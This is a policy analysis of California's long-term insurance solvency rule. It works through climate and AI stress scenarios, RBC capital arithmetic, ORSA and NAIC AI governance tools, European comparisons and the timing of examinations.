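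That guidance includes the April 2025 paper on climate risk from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. Many supervisors start with scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors. Each scenario begins with a story about climate policy, such as governments delaying action and then imposing it abruptly. Climate and economic models turn the story into yearly figures for carbon prices, temperatures, economic growth and interest rates. Insurers then work out how those conditions would affect their claims and investments.

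The designers must also decide whether insurers may assume changes to their business during the projection period. Keeping the business fixed makes the results easier to compare and prevents a company from avoiding a bad result by assuming that it would have sold the right bonds in time. But a fixed business becomes unrealistic over decades, since no insurer will sell the same policies to the same customers until 2050.

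The California Department of Insurance says it drew on the experience of supervisors including the Bank of England, which ran such an exercise in 2021. The Bank gave large British banks and insurers three scenarios for the next thirty years. In the first, governments acted on emissions immediately. In the second, they waited until 2031, which made the transition sudden and disorderly. In the third, they took no further action, and the world became 3.3 degrees Celsius warmer than before industrialization. Companies applied these scenarios to their balance sheets from the end of 2020.

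The Bank published the results in May 2022. With no further action, general insurers expected their average annual losses to rise by about 50 percent in Britain and 70 percent in the United States by the end of the scenario. Across banks and insurers, the Bank estimated that climate risks could reduce annual profits by 10 to 15 percent on average. It did not use the exercise to set capital requirements. It found large differences in how companies estimated their losses, even though they had the same scenarios and months of guidance. California's insurers will probably differ much more because each chooses its own scenarios.

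### Scenarios for AI

Climate scenarios can extend to 2050 because physics constrains how much warming follows from a given amount of emissions. No comparable constraint links the growth of AI to insurance losses. Insurers would have to adapt published AI scenarios written for other purposes, and the best-known of these end around 2030.

In October 2023, the British Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. They vary in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In one scenario AI falls short of expectations, and in another it disrupts the workforce. An insurer could use the first to test its technology shares and the second to test its loans to companies that AI might displace. But the office wrote the scenarios to help governments think about policy, so an insurer would have to add its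 own figures for claims costs and share prices.

*AI 2027*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in April 2025, is more detailed, but it too ends around 2030. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone, an outcome insurers could not prepare for by holding more capital.

Insurers have somewhat better material for projecting cyber risk. In 2023 Lloyd's published a scenario in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Insurers would pay only part of that loss.

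An insurer can instead build a scenario from the quantities that determine its own losses. For a fault in an AI model that many of its customers use, the calculation might be:

Loss = customers using the model × share who face a claim × average cost of a claim

Suppose 1,000 of an insurer's business customers use the same AI model. If a fault leads to claims against 20 percent of them, at an average of $300,000 per claim, the loss is $60 million. Varying the average cost from $200,000 to $400,000 gives a loss of $40 million to $80 million. Varying the share of customers facing a claim from 2 to 30 percent instead gives a wider range, from $6 million to $90 million. The insurer would therefore learn more from studying how a fault spreads than from refining its estimate of the cost per claim.

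For 2040 and 2050, it makes sense to vary the structure of the market as well as the numbers. If the 1,000 customers were split evenly among five unrelated models, the same fault would cost $12 million. If the law made AI developers pay for most failures, insurers of ordinary businesses might lose very little, while an insurer of developers could lose far more.

### A worked stress test

A hypothetical insurer with $300 million of adjusted capital and an authorized control level of $75 million has an RBC ratio of 400 percent, which makes it stronger than the California insurer in the earlier examples. In the hypothetical insurer's 2030 scenario, after reinsurance, the AI fault above costs it $60 million, its AI-related investments lose $30 million and a wildfire costs it $75 million.

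| What happens | Loss | Capital left | RBC ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $300 million | 400% |
| AI investments fall | $30 million | $270 million | 360% |
| AI claims | $60 million | $240 million | 320% |
| Wildfire | $75 million | $225 million | 300% |
| AI claims and investments | $90 million | $210 million | 280% |
| AI investments and wildfire | $105 million | $195 million | 260% |
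| AI claims and wildfire | $135 million | $165 million | 220% |
| All three | $165 million | $135 million | 180% |

The insurer could absorb any two of these losses and stay above 200 percent. If all three occurred, it would lose $165 million, fall below that level and have to submit a recovery plan. To stay at 200 percent, it would need $150 million left after the losses, so it would have to start with $315 million, $15 million more than it has.

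The shortfall appears only when the insurer adds the AI losses, which neither version of the rule requires. The stress tests in the June notice would miss it because they cover the wildfire, after which the insurer still has a comfortable 300 percent, and a transition scenario that need not involve AI.

Whether to add the losses together is a matter of judgment. If the insurer instead combined them using the RBC formula's square root, which the NAIC calls a covariance adjustment, the total would be about $101 million and the ratio would be 266 percent. The choice of method therefore determines whether the same three estimates put the insurer below the 200 percent level or well above it.

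The square root suits losses with separate causes, but one AI fault could cause both claims and investment losses. Suppose each of the three losses has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. If they are independent, the chance of all three in the same year is 1 in 125,000. If AI investments also fall in half of the years that have a major AI fault, the chance rises to 1 in 5,000.

The example simplifies a great deal. It holds the authorized control level constant, although unpaid claims would tend to raise it and a smaller share portfolio would tend to lower it. It also leaves out tax and profit from the rest of the business. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

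| Changed assumption | RBC ratio after all three losses |
|---|---|
| None | 180% |
| The authorized control level rises by 10 percent | 164% |
| The rest of the business earns $20 million that year | 207% |
| Lower taxes make up for 21 percent of the losses | 226% |
| AI claims cost twice as much | 100% |

The tax saving looks too high because an insurer with heavy losses may have no taxable profit to set them against, and regulators limit how much of a future tax saving it can count as capital. The last row matters most because AI claims of $120 million would put the insurer very near the level at which the commissioner may take control. Varying just one input gave a range of $6 million to $90 million for the AI loss, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

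The result also depends on when the losses occur. If the wildfire struck in 2030, the AI claims came in 2031 and the investments fell in 2032, the insurer might retain $20 million of profit between each loss and the next. It would finish with $175 million, or 233 percent.

The insurer can also run the test backward, starting from the result it wants to avoid. After the wildfire and the investment loss, it can pay $45 million of AI claims, or 150 claims of $300,000, before its ratio drops below 200 percent. The insurer then has to consider whether one fault could produce claims against more than 15 percent of the customers using the model. That question is easier to investigate than the total cost of AI failures in 2030.

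To close the $15 million gap, the insurer could retain more profit or buy $15 million of additional reinsurance, if it can find reinsurers willing to cover AI. It could also close the gap by lowering policy limits enough to cut AI claims by a quarter, selling half of its AI-related investments, or helping customers protect their homes, if that reduced the wildfire loss by a fifth. Knowing the capital figure lets the insurer compare the costs of these responses.

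### The dispute over planning to 2050

The American Property and Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, objects to planning this far ahead. Hilton quotes a comment letter on the October draft in which Mark Sektnan, a vice president of the association, wrote that property and casualty insurers have a short-duration business model and generally plan for three to five years. Sektnan also wrote that nobody can model what managers will do decades from now. He argued that managers should concentrate on immediate risks because long-term analysis is highly uncertain and "unlikely to produce actionable insights."

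This objection has some merit. Most property policies last a year, so an insurer that sees claims rising can charge more at the next renewal, lower its limits or stop selling the cover. It does not need capital in 2028 for policies it might sell in 2049. Holding that capital for two decades would be expensive, and customers would probably pay some of the cost.

The Department says in its workshop invitation that insurers already use long-term planning tools internally. Public Citizen and Americans for Financial Reform argued in their 2025 letter that existing risk management may not adequately capture risks that take a long time to develop. National guidance partly supports that view. For the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), the yearly report in which larger insurers assess their own risks and capital, the NAIC asks about capital needs over the "business planning time horizon," so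 a company that plans three years ahead can limit its assessment to three years.

The Department's June press release also quotes outside experts in support of the rule. Carolyn Kousky of the Environmental Defense Fund called for long-term planning by insurance regulators to prepare "for a future that will look different from our past." Sean Carmody, a former executive at Australia's insurance regulator, described scenario analysis as a way to explore a range of plausible futures, including ones shaped by rapid technological innovation. His argument applies equally to AI and climate, but the rule requires stress tests only for climate.

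Repricing does not help with a sudden large loss or with liability policies already sold. An insurer's investments also do not renew every year. A 30-year bond bought in 2028 matures in 2058, after the rule's last projection date. Customers may be unable to afford the prices that keep an insurer solvent. Companies in the Bank of England's exercise expected to pass some of their climate costs on to customers, which protects the insurer but does not reduce the risk.

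Sektnan's point about managers' future decisions is also weaker than it sounds. An insurer can apply the scenario to its current business, as the Bank required, and describe its likely response separately. The result shows what would happen if the insurer did nothing, which is unrealistic as a forecast but a sensible basis for deciding what to do.

The trade association's argument about cost is stronger. It argues that smaller insurers would have to build modeling teams or hire outside experts, at a cost likely to exceed the benefits. In the June notice, the Department estimates an average direct cost of $1,422 per insurer, based on a total of $151,000 divided among 106 companies. Even if all of that money went to ten insurers above the $50 million threshold, each would have about $15,000. That might pay for a few weeks of one analyst's time, but not for stress tests of wildfire and transition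 risk at three dates plus a serious analysis of AI, unless the insurer had already done most of the work.

### What an AI projection to 2050 can inform

Capital is a poor use for a 2050 AI projection, because small changes in the assumed growth rate produce very different answers. Suppose the worked insurer's capital and authorized control level both grow by 4 percent a year from 2030, which keeps its ratio at 400 percent before any loss. The possible AI claims loss starts at $60 million, or 80 percentage points of the ratio, and grows at a rate g. After n years, the ratio following such a loss is:

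RBC ratio = 400% − 80% × ((1 + g) ÷ 1.04)ⁿ

| Yearly growth in the possible AI loss | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 320% | 320% | 320% |
| 8 percent | 320% | 283% | 230% |
| 12 percent | 320% | 232% | 48% |

At 4 percent annual growth, the event would not threaten the insurer's solvency in 2050, but at 12 percent it would leave the insurer well within the range where the commissioner must take control. No one has the evidence to choose between these rates. AI use could grow much faster than 12 percent a year while the possible loss shrinks, because the systems become more reliable or the law shifts liability to their developers.

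An insurer that raised capital in 2028 to meet the bottom right figure would be relying on an assumption it had made up and ignoring twenty years of opportunities to change its policies. By contrast, many of the customers, contracts and investments that will matter in 2030 already exist, and some liability claims from that period will come from policies the insurer is selling now. The insurer can therefore reasonably use the 2030 projection to set a capital margin, provided it tests a wide range of losses.

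The long projections are more useful for decisions that are hard to reverse, and life insurers make many of these. Suppose a life insurer expects to pay its annuity customers $200 million a year for as long as they live, and AI-assisted medicine lengthens their lives by an average of two years. If the extra payments come 35 and 36 years from now, they total $400 million, or about $100 million in today's money at a 4 percent discount rate. The insurer can't reprice annuities it has already sold, so it has a reason to consider that possibility now, even though it can't say how likely it is.

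Property insurers have fewer commitments of that length. For them, a useful 2050 analysis would identify developments that should prompt a change of course and the insurer's planned response to each. An insurer might plan to lower its policy limits if more than half of its business customers depend on one AI model, or to buy a different kind of reinsurance if its current reinsurers start excluding AI. Such plans are more robust than a dollar estimate because they don't require the insurer to know when, or whether, the change will happen.

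### Investment targets

Larger insurers must also set long-term investment targets and choose metrics to measure their progress. The California Department of Insurance's October draft requires them to explain how they chose each target and the base period from which they measure progress. They must also describe their methods, interim checkpoints, plan for reaching each target and progress so far, and identify any international or internal standards that match their approach.

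For physical risk, an insurer that owns many California municipal bonds might reduce the share from towns with severe wildfire risk. If those bonds made up 12 percent of its portfolio at the end of 2027, it could aim for 9 percent by 2033 and 6 percent by 2040. The insurer would use this share as its metric, but it should also record why the share fell, because the share can fall without any sales if a town becomes a safer borrower by clearing brush and improving its water supply.

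The June notice no longer includes a request for a technology target, so an insurer can choose whether to set one for AI. A limit on concentration would probably work better than a long-term target. The insurer might cap its exposure to any single technology company at 2 percent of its portfolio, counting the company's shares, bonds and data center leases together. Such a limit stays useful when the leading companies change. A 2050 target for the total share of AI investments would mean little if almost every company in the portfolio depended on AI by then.

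An investment target that reduces one risk can also increase another. Selling oil company bonds and buying technology bonds would help an insurer meet a target for transition risk, but could increase its losses if AI companies do badly. The June notice would have the insurer measure the change in transition risk, but not necessarily the added AI risk. The insurer should therefore rerun its full stress test, including the AI losses, before it commits to a target.

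### New products and expertise

The October draft also requires insurers to describe how they will identify opportunities for new products and analyze them financially. It does not require them to sell any of these products, and an insurer could conclude after an honest analysis that AI cover was too risky to offer.

A good analysis would limit sales of a new product according to the loss it could add in a severe case. Suppose the insurer in the worked example is considering an AI policy with a $250,000 limit, and caps the product's added losses from a single fault at $10 million. If one in ten customers would claim the full limit after such a fault, each policy adds an average of $25,000, so the insurer can sell 400 policies to customers who use the same AI model. It could sell more if its customers used several unrelated models. An expected profit on each policy would not justify exceeding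 the $10 million cap, since all of the claims could arrive together.

The insurer must also say whether it will develop its expertise in climate and technology risk internally or buy it. Wildfire expertise is relatively easy to buy because specialist firms have sold catastrophe models for decades. AI expertise is harder to find because it requires understanding both how a model fails and which policies would cover the damage. An engineer may know only the first, and an underwriter only the second. The company that sells an insurer its AI systems may also offer to assess them, but it has a financial interest in a favorable assessment.

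Actuaries will have to connect this knowledge to the insurer's capital. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 55* guides actuaries who evaluate an insurer's resilience by assessing whether its capital is adequate. It covers life, health, and property and casualty insurers. Actuaries still need someone to supply a credible estimate of AI losses.

### Targets for underwriting and alternatives to withdrawal

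In their July 2026 letter, Public Citizen and other groups say they want the targets to cover underwriting and operations as well as investments. They argue that physical risk is most visible in the policies insurers sell, and cite an estimate that climate change now causes $30 billion of insured losses a year worldwide. They also cite the Department's finding that insurers could lose up to $40 billion on investments in power, fossil fuel and car companies.

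Their case for underwriting targets is strong on solvency grounds. In the worked example, the insurer lost $135 million on wildfire and AI claims from the policies it sold, and $30 million on its investments. A rule that requires targets only for investments leaves the larger exposure without one. An underwriting target for AI might cap the claims that a single model could cause at $45 million, the most the insurer can pay in the combined scenario while staying at 200 percent.

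The groups also want insurers to set science-based targets for cutting emissions, without using carbon credits to meet them. The targets would include emissions from the companies they insure and invest in, which make up about 95 percent of an insurer's total, according to the letter. This demand fits less easily in a solvency rule. An insurer that stops covering coal mines may reduce its transition risk, but it barely affects the wildfires it will pay for. The rule's legal basis is the duty to seek capital for risks that the RBC formula misses, so the Department would struggle to justify an emissions target that does not reduce an insurer's own losses.

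The disagreement over withdrawal is harder to resolve. Leaving a risky area is often the quickest way for an insurer to protect its capital. If the insurer in the worked example dropped enough homes to halve its wildfire loss, its ratio after all three events would be 230 percent instead of 180, without raising new capital. But many of the homeowners it dropped would have to rely on the FAIR Plan, California's insurer of last resort, or go without coverage. An examiner who looked only at the insurer's projections could regard the withdrawal as a success.

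Public Citizen and its co-signers would require insurers to prepare five-, ten- and twenty-year plans to keep covering the places and customers they now serve. They also want more discounts for homes and communities that reduce their risk, and grants to help low- and moderate-income households pay for the work. Insurance Journal's account of the final rule mentions neither coverage plans nor underwriting targets.

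A binding promise to stay for twenty years would be dangerous for an insurer that could not be sure of charging enough. If its prices fell behind its claims, its losses would use up the capital that the rule is supposed to protect. Requiring insurers to analyze the alternatives before withdrawing would cost far less, and the example suggests that the analysis could find a way to stay. The insurer reaches 200 percent by reducing its wildfire loss by a fifth, and it can keep its customers if safer homes achieve that reduction.

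The letter discusses withdrawal only for climate risks, but insurers can also withdraw from AI risks by adding exclusions. An insurer that excluded AI from every policy could report projected AI claims losses near zero for 2030, 2040 and 2050, if courts upheld the exclusions. Its business customers would then bear the losses themselves, and some might be unable to pay the people their AI systems had harmed.

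## Reusing work done under other insurance rules

Larger insurers already assess their own risks every year, and many also answer regulators' questions about climate change and AI. Neither the October 2025 draft nor the June 2026 notice stops an insurer from using this work in its California file, but neither includes a provision allowing a report written under another rule to replace any part of the file. In practice, an insurer can reuse much of this material for 2030 but very little for 2040 or 2050, and its existing material on AI will mostly concern the treatment of customers.

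### The yearly solvency assessment

The Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) comes closest to what California requires. State regulators developed it after the 2008 financial crisis, when losses at a non-insurance unit in London endangered the whole of American International Group, according to the NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment*. An insurer identifies the risks that could prevent it from paying policyholders, tests them under normal and stressed conditions, and compares the capital it needs with the capital it has. It then gives regulators a confidential summary. Regulators nationwide receive about 300 of these summaries a year, about 200 of which cover whole insurance groups.

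The California Insurance Code's *§ 935.1* (2026) applies the state's ORSA law to insurers domiciled in California. Under *§ 935.6* (2013), an insurer is exempt only if its own yearly premium is below $500 million and its group's premium is below a set limit, which the NAIC puts at $1 billion. An independent California insurer with $60 million of premium therefore needs no ORSA, but it is above the solvency rule's $50 million threshold. If a group with $3 billion of premium bought that insurer, the insurer would lose its exemption.

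Hilton reported that Mark Sektnan of the American Property and Casualty Insurance Association complained that California's threshold was "much lower" than the one for ORSA. The complaint is strongest for independent insurers with $50 million to $500 million of premium, because they must write the California analysis without an ORSA to draw on. The insurer with $400 million of premium in the earlier examples would be in this position unless it belonged to a large group.

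The ORSA threshold also counts reinsurance that a company sells to insurers outside its own group, while the $50 million threshold counts only direct premium. A California reinsurer with $2 billion of such reinsurance and no direct premium would therefore have to prepare an ORSA every year without reaching the $50 million threshold.

In a marked-up revision of its guidance manual, the NAIC (2025) says a commissioner may require an ORSA from an otherwise exempt smaller insurer in unusual circumstances, including concern about a rapidly growing concentration of risk. A small liability insurer whose customers all depend on one AI model might raise that concern, so the Department could examine its AI exposure even if it were below $50 million.

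Insurers that exceed the ORSA exemption limit get time to prepare. Under the manual, a company that first exceeds the limit at the end of 2026 would assess its position as of the end of 2027 and file by the end of 2028. Its California file would be due on 1 January 2028, before its first ORSA report.

### What an ORSA supplies, and what it lacks

In the manual, the period for judging capital needs is a longer business cycle, "e.g., the next one to three years." In a letter included in the NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026), the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, puts the usual business planning period at three to five years. An ORSA prepared in 2027 with a three-year horizon would reach 2030, so it could supply much of the first California projection. Even a five-year horizon would reach only 2032.

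Life insurers may be able to reuse more of their existing work. Their trade group points out that the period over which a company measures a risk can extend well beyond its business plan, possibly over the lifetime of a policy. An insurer that already models annuity payments into the 2050s could change its assumptions about how long customers live and use the results for California's later dates.

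AI belongs in an ORSA if the insurer considers it a material risk. The NAIC's manual covers emerging risks and existing ones that are likely to grow, but its example categories are credit, market, liquidity, underwriting and operational risk. A single AI fault can cause losses in several of these. In the stress test described earlier, the insurer lost $60 million on AI claims and $30 million on AI-related investments. Its ORSA would probably record the claims under underwriting risk and the investment losses under market risk, without showing the $90 million total for AI.

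A change to ORSA reports planned for December 2026 would help only partly. Regulators want each report to break down capital needs by category of risk, because a single ratio can hide what drives them. Their first version called for the amount of capital "allocated to" each category. The life insurers' group objected that this would be artificial for companies that plan their capital as a whole, and the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, which represents property and casualty insurers, raised similar concerns. By July the regulators had softened the wording to a summary of how each category contributes to the total. That is a reasonable compromise for ORSA, but an insurer preparing its California file will still have to find the AI losses within each category and add them up.

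In comments published with the July papers, Julie Lederer, an actuary at Missouri's insurance department, suggested a method that would make this easier. An insurer without elaborate models could describe perhaps ten scenarios for the coming year, from the most likely to a very bad shock, and estimate how much capital it would lose in each. She also noted that the RBC formula doesn't show the range of events that might affect a company. An insurer could make a failed AI model one of its ten scenarios and reuse the result in its California file.

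The manual allows a qualitative assessment where measurement methods are not well established, and it prescribes no standard stresses. An insurer could therefore have an acceptable ORSA that discusses AI in two paragraphs with no figures. But the commissioner may suggest assumptions and scenarios, so the Department could use the ORSA process to get several insurers to test the same AI failure.

An insurer may run its stress tests for the whole group, but California's threshold and duties apply to each company. A group with $5 billion of capital could easily absorb a $90 million AI loss. If the loss fell on a California subsidiary the size of the insurer in the stress test, the subsidiary's RBC ratio would drop from 400 to 280 percent. Its parent might send money, but the manual warns that capital may not move freely between companies in a group. The subsidiary should ask for its own share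 of each group result. If another state leads the group's supervision, the group's report goes to that state first, and the Department may have to request it.

An ORSA also has no required section on the technologies that policyholders use to reduce losses, on long-term investment targets or on new products for emerging technologies. But the chief risk officer or another responsible executive must sign it and confirm that the board or a board committee has received a copy, a safeguard that the October draft lacks. An insurer could get the same scrutiny for its California analysis by sending both documents to the board together.

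The NAIC lets insurers cite other documents in an ORSA, as long as regulators can see them. A company could write one detailed AI analysis and cite it in both its ORSA and its California assessment. PwC's *CFPB agenda, credit risk, supervision and insurer solvency* (2026) advises California insurers to check whether their ORSA work captures risks that emerge over a long period. According to PwC's summary, the June proposal still includes the reasons for choosing scenarios, sensitivity analysis and areas of uncertainty. A well-documented ORSA would supply all of these for the early years.

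### The climate survey

State regulators also run a yearly climate risk survey through the NAIC. It covers insurers that are licensed in a participating state and have at least $100 million in premiums nationwide. California has long collected the answers and published them online. Since 2022 the questions have followed the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures and have been grouped under governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

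Because the survey covers insurers based on where they are licensed rather than on their legal home, it includes large companies that the solvency rule does not cover, such as State Farm General.

For a California insurer, the survey answers are a useful start on the climate parts of the file. They should already explain who is responsible for climate risk, which scenarios the company has considered and what it measures. But California's stress tests need financial results at three fixed dates, while the survey lets the insurer choose its own short, medium and long term and answer largely in prose. The survey also has no section on AI, so the answers won't cover technology.

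Publication probably makes the answers more cautious too. A company has little reason to tell competitors and investors that a bad wildfire year would bring it close to regulatory action. An insurer that copies the public text into a confidential file therefore gives up the main advantage of confidentiality, which is that it can be more candid. It should still compare the two documents, because an examiner could reasonably ask why it told the public a risk was minor when the confidential file shows that risk using up a third of its spare capital.

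For the transition stress test, an insurer might use emissions data reported under California's separate law on corporate greenhouse gas reporting. In December 2025, the state's Air Resources Board proposed exempting insurers from emissions reporting, and the Sabin Center, a climate law institute at Columbia University, urged it not to. Even with an exemption, the law could still help an insurer test its bonds. The insurer needs to know the emissions of the companies that issued the bonds, and the law requires large companies in other industries to report theirs.

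### AI rules built around customers

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. By late 2025, about two dozen states and the District of Columbia had issued it as their own guidance. Under the bulletin, an insurer should keep a written program for the AI systems it uses in decisions about customers. The program should cover who is responsible for each system, how the insurer tests it, and how the insurer checks suppliers' models and data. Controls should be stricter where a system could do customers more harm.

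California was not among those states. It had issued its own bulletin in June 2022, warning insurers that algorithms and outside data could lead to unlawful discrimination and telling them to check their tools before using them for marketing, pricing, underwriting or claims. Since January 2025, a state law has also barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make that decision, and the insurer must periodically review the tool's performance. A California company that sells policies in Connecticut or Pennsylvania has to follow the NAIC bulletin there, so it may already have the written program.

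The NAIC's AI evaluation tool gives regulators a common way to check such programs. Its four parts cover how much AI the insurer uses, how it governs that use, details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind its models, according to Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. California and 11 other states began testing the tool in March 2026. Trade groups had already criticized the project heavily, Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. In February, the NAIC (2026) recorded proposed wording that addressed part of their concern by clarifying that the governance questions do not create new requirements.

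In June, the NAIC (2026) recorded that some pilot states were using the tool in financial examinations and financial analysis, as well as in reviews of how insurers treat customers. The NAIC's Financial Condition Committee, which oversees solvency work, received a briefing on it in the spring, according to Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026). California's examiners could therefore see an insurer's answers about AI governance alongside its long-term plan.

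The clearest outcome of the pilot so far is a revised questionnaire. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026) reported that by August regulators were calling it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) reported that regulators planned to survey companies until the end of September and to open version 5.0 for 30 days of public comment that month. The NAIC (2026) said in February that it might adopt the tool at its fall meeting. The public may never learn what individual insurers answered, because states planned to use their examination powers to keep the responses confidential.

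In November 2026 the Department began its own inquiry, the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Survey. Insurers have until 30 December to describe how they use and oversee AI, what role outside suppliers play and how AI has affected their operations, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The Department has also scheduled an online workshop for 15 December, open to consumers, companies and researchers, on topics including fairness, privacy, human oversight and insurers' responsibility for their suppliers' technology. It will use what it learns to decide whether consumers need more safeguards. Oakdale Leader's *Effort focuses on safeguards for AI in insurance* (2026) describes the aim as protecting consumers while supporting responsible innovation.

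### From fair treatment to capital

Regulators use these AI rules mainly to check that insurers treat customers lawfully and keep control of their systems. The solvency rule requires an insurer to consider how AI could affect its capital, so a system can do well under one set of requirements and badly under the other. For example, a pricing model that undercharges every customer by the same percentage doesn't discriminate, but it could cost the insurer millions. Overcharging a small minority group may be illegal even if it improves the insurer's results that year.

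Good AI governance records nevertheless contain much of what an insurer needs for a capital estimate. For a system that handles claims, the insurer could calculate:

Loss = decisions per month × error rate × average cost of an error × months until discovery

Suppose the records show that a system handles 2,000 claims a month and that staff review its accuracy every six months. If it overpays 5 percent of claims by an average of $1,500, the insurer loses $900,000 between reviews. If a supplier's faulty update raises the error rate to 50 percent, the loss is $9 million, just below the $10 million that the California insurer in the earlier examples treats as material. The number of decisions and the time between reviews come from the records, and test results may suggest a normal error rate. Someone still has to estimate how bad a faulty update could be and what each error would cost.

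Governance records help much less with AI losses outside the insurer's own systems. An insurer could have an excellent program for its claims software and still not know that 1,500 of its business customers rely on the same AI agent. The bulletin's controls don't cover the insurer's data-center bonds either. For those exposures, the insurer needs records from its underwriters and investment managers.

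An insurer that answers the Department's survey in December 2026 can start its materiality assessment with its list of AI systems and suppliers. It will have to update the list, since the California solvency file is not due until a year later. It should also describe its systems consistently in both documents. If the survey response describes a claims system that pays most customers automatically, a solvency file that assumes an adjuster checks every payment will understate the possible loss.

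### Europe, Britain and the international supervisors

PwC notes that similar requirements have long existed abroad, citing the European Union's Solvency II and Britain's Solvency UK. Both require nearly every insurer to assess its own risks and capital needs. The EU exempts very small insurers that meet certain conditions, including a limit on yearly premiums that has been €5 million and rises to €15 million in 2027. An insurer at California's $50 million threshold, which is low compared with the American ORSA limit, would normally have to do such an assessment in Europe.

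Neither regime has a separate capital charge for AI. Both mainly require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. The standard formula covers failures of systems and staff with an operational risk charge based largely on premiums and expected claims, so replacing half the claims staff with an AI system would not by itself change the charge. However, an insurer must include AI in its own assessment if it is a material risk. Supervisors can also require extra capital when the formula fits an insurer's risks badly, a power that California's rule does not provide.

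European rules also treat climate in more detail than AI. From 30 January 2027, EU insurers with material climate exposure must analyze at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below 2 degrees Celsius and one with significantly more. Smaller, simpler insurers are exempt. The rules have no matching requirement for AI. In August 2025 EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, issued an opinion on AI, but it deals with governance, including data quality, human oversight, fairness and cybersecurity.

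In July 2025, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors published a paper on supervising AI. It explains how to apply the association's existing principles to AI, focusing mainly on governance, robustness, transparency and fairness, and sets no new capital requirement. The principles already call for insurers to manage all their material risks and assess whether they have enough capital, so they cover material AI risks, as ORSA does. A California insurer could use the paper to improve its controls, but not to estimate the cost of an AI failure.

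### Is California's rule the first of its kind?

In its June press release, the California Department of Insurance called the rule "the first such regulation for any U.S. state." Whether that is true depends on what "such" means. States have required large insurers to assess their future solvency since ORSA began in 2015. In 2021 New York added climate change to its regulation on insurers' risk management and, in detailed guidance, told its domestic insurers to analyze climate scenarios. Connecticut issued similar guidance in 2022.

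California's rule goes further in some respects. New York and Connecticut have issued guidance on what supervisors expect, while California has adopted a regulation with fixed projection dates up to 2050. It covers technology as well as climate and applies the full analysis to insurers far too small for ORSA. PwC notes that many of the individual requirements are not new, but that California brings them together in a solvency framework. If the Department's claim is only about combining them, it is probably right. The claim is weaker for AI, because an insurer can meet the June version's requirements without testing any AI scenarios.

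The California Department of Insurance says it borrowed from supervisors in Europe, Canada and Singapore, and European supervisors can already require insurers to hold more capital for a risk that the standard formula misses. This makes it harder to defend the Department's announcement, when the rule became final, that California "sets global standard for insurance resilience."

### The duties compared

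The entry for California's rule follows the June 2026 notice.

| Duty | Covered firms | Horizon | Treatment of AI | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California solvency rule | Domestic insurers above $50 million of direct premium, for the full analysis | 2030, 2040 and 2050 | Technology risk, analyzed if material; no stress test | Confidential |
| ORSA | Insurers with $500 million of premium, or in groups with $1 billion | Usually one to five years | Included if the insurer finds it material | Confidential |
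| Climate survey | Insurers with $100 million of premium and a license in a participating state | Chosen by the insurer | None | Public |
| NAIC model bulletin | Insurers in states that adopted it | Current use | Written program to control decisions about customers | Regulators can request the records |
| NAIC evaluation tool | Insurers that pilot states select | Current use | Extent of use, governance, high-risk systems and data | Confidential |
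| California's 2022 bulletin and health insurance law | Insurers in California; health insurers for medical decisions | Current use | Limits on discrimination and automated denials | Regulators can request the records |
| California's 2026 AI survey | Insurers answering the Department | Current use | Use, oversight, suppliers and operational effects | Public workshop; survey answers go to the Department |
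| EU and British solvency rules | Nearly all insurers | One year for the capital formula, longer for the insurer's own assessment | Included if material; no separate charge | Own assessment confidential; yearly solvency report public |

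## How examiners will review the analysis

The Department's examiners will read an insurer's long-term analysis during its next financial examination. Up to five years can pass between examinations, so an insurer could finish its AI section in 2027 and wait until 2032 before anyone outside the company questions it.

### From the first request to the report

The commissioner may examine an insurer at any time and must examine every insurer licensed in California at least every five years, according to *SB 1209 (Allen)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Insurance's analysis of a bill on examinations. For insurers based elsewhere, the Department can largely rely on the home state's examination work.

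State examiners generally follow an NAIC handbook. They learn how the company makes its money, list its main risks and evaluate how it controls each one. They then concentrate their testing on the risks that remain after those controls. The long-term file will probably matter most at the start, when examiners decide what to investigate.

The company must give examiners free access to its books, records and computer files, and the commissioner can issue subpoenas and question people under oath. To check an AI section, examiners might ask for the insurer's list of AI systems, the test results for its claims software, its reinsurance contracts and the spreadsheets behind its projections. They could have asked for all of this before the rule. The rule's main practical effect on examinations is that the company must also write an analysis of 2040, which no law required before.

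Once the examination ends, the examiner in charge has 60 days to file a sworn report. The Department sends the report to the company, which has 30 days to respond. The commissioner then has 30 days to adopt the report, change it, or reject it and reopen the examination. If examiners finished on 30 June 2028 and everyone used all the time allowed, the commissioner would have until 28 October to decide.

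The report can include recommendations. For example, the California Department of Insurance's *Report of Examination* (2020) has separate headings for recommendations from the current and previous examinations. If examiners always waited until the next examination to check for corrections, a company could take years to fix a weak AI analysis without anyone noticing.

### When examiners will first read a file

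In the June notice published by the California Office of Administrative Law, the Department says it completes about 28 examinations a year. If it started on the 106 affected insurers in January 2028 and kept to that pace, it would have reviewed 28 by the end of that year, 84 by the end of 2030 and the last in October 2031. The law allows five years, which would require only 22 examinations a year.

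An individual insurer could wait longer than that. If examiners finish examining a company in December 2027, the law doesn't require them to return until December 2032. By then the rule's short-term projection, for 2030, would be two years out of date.

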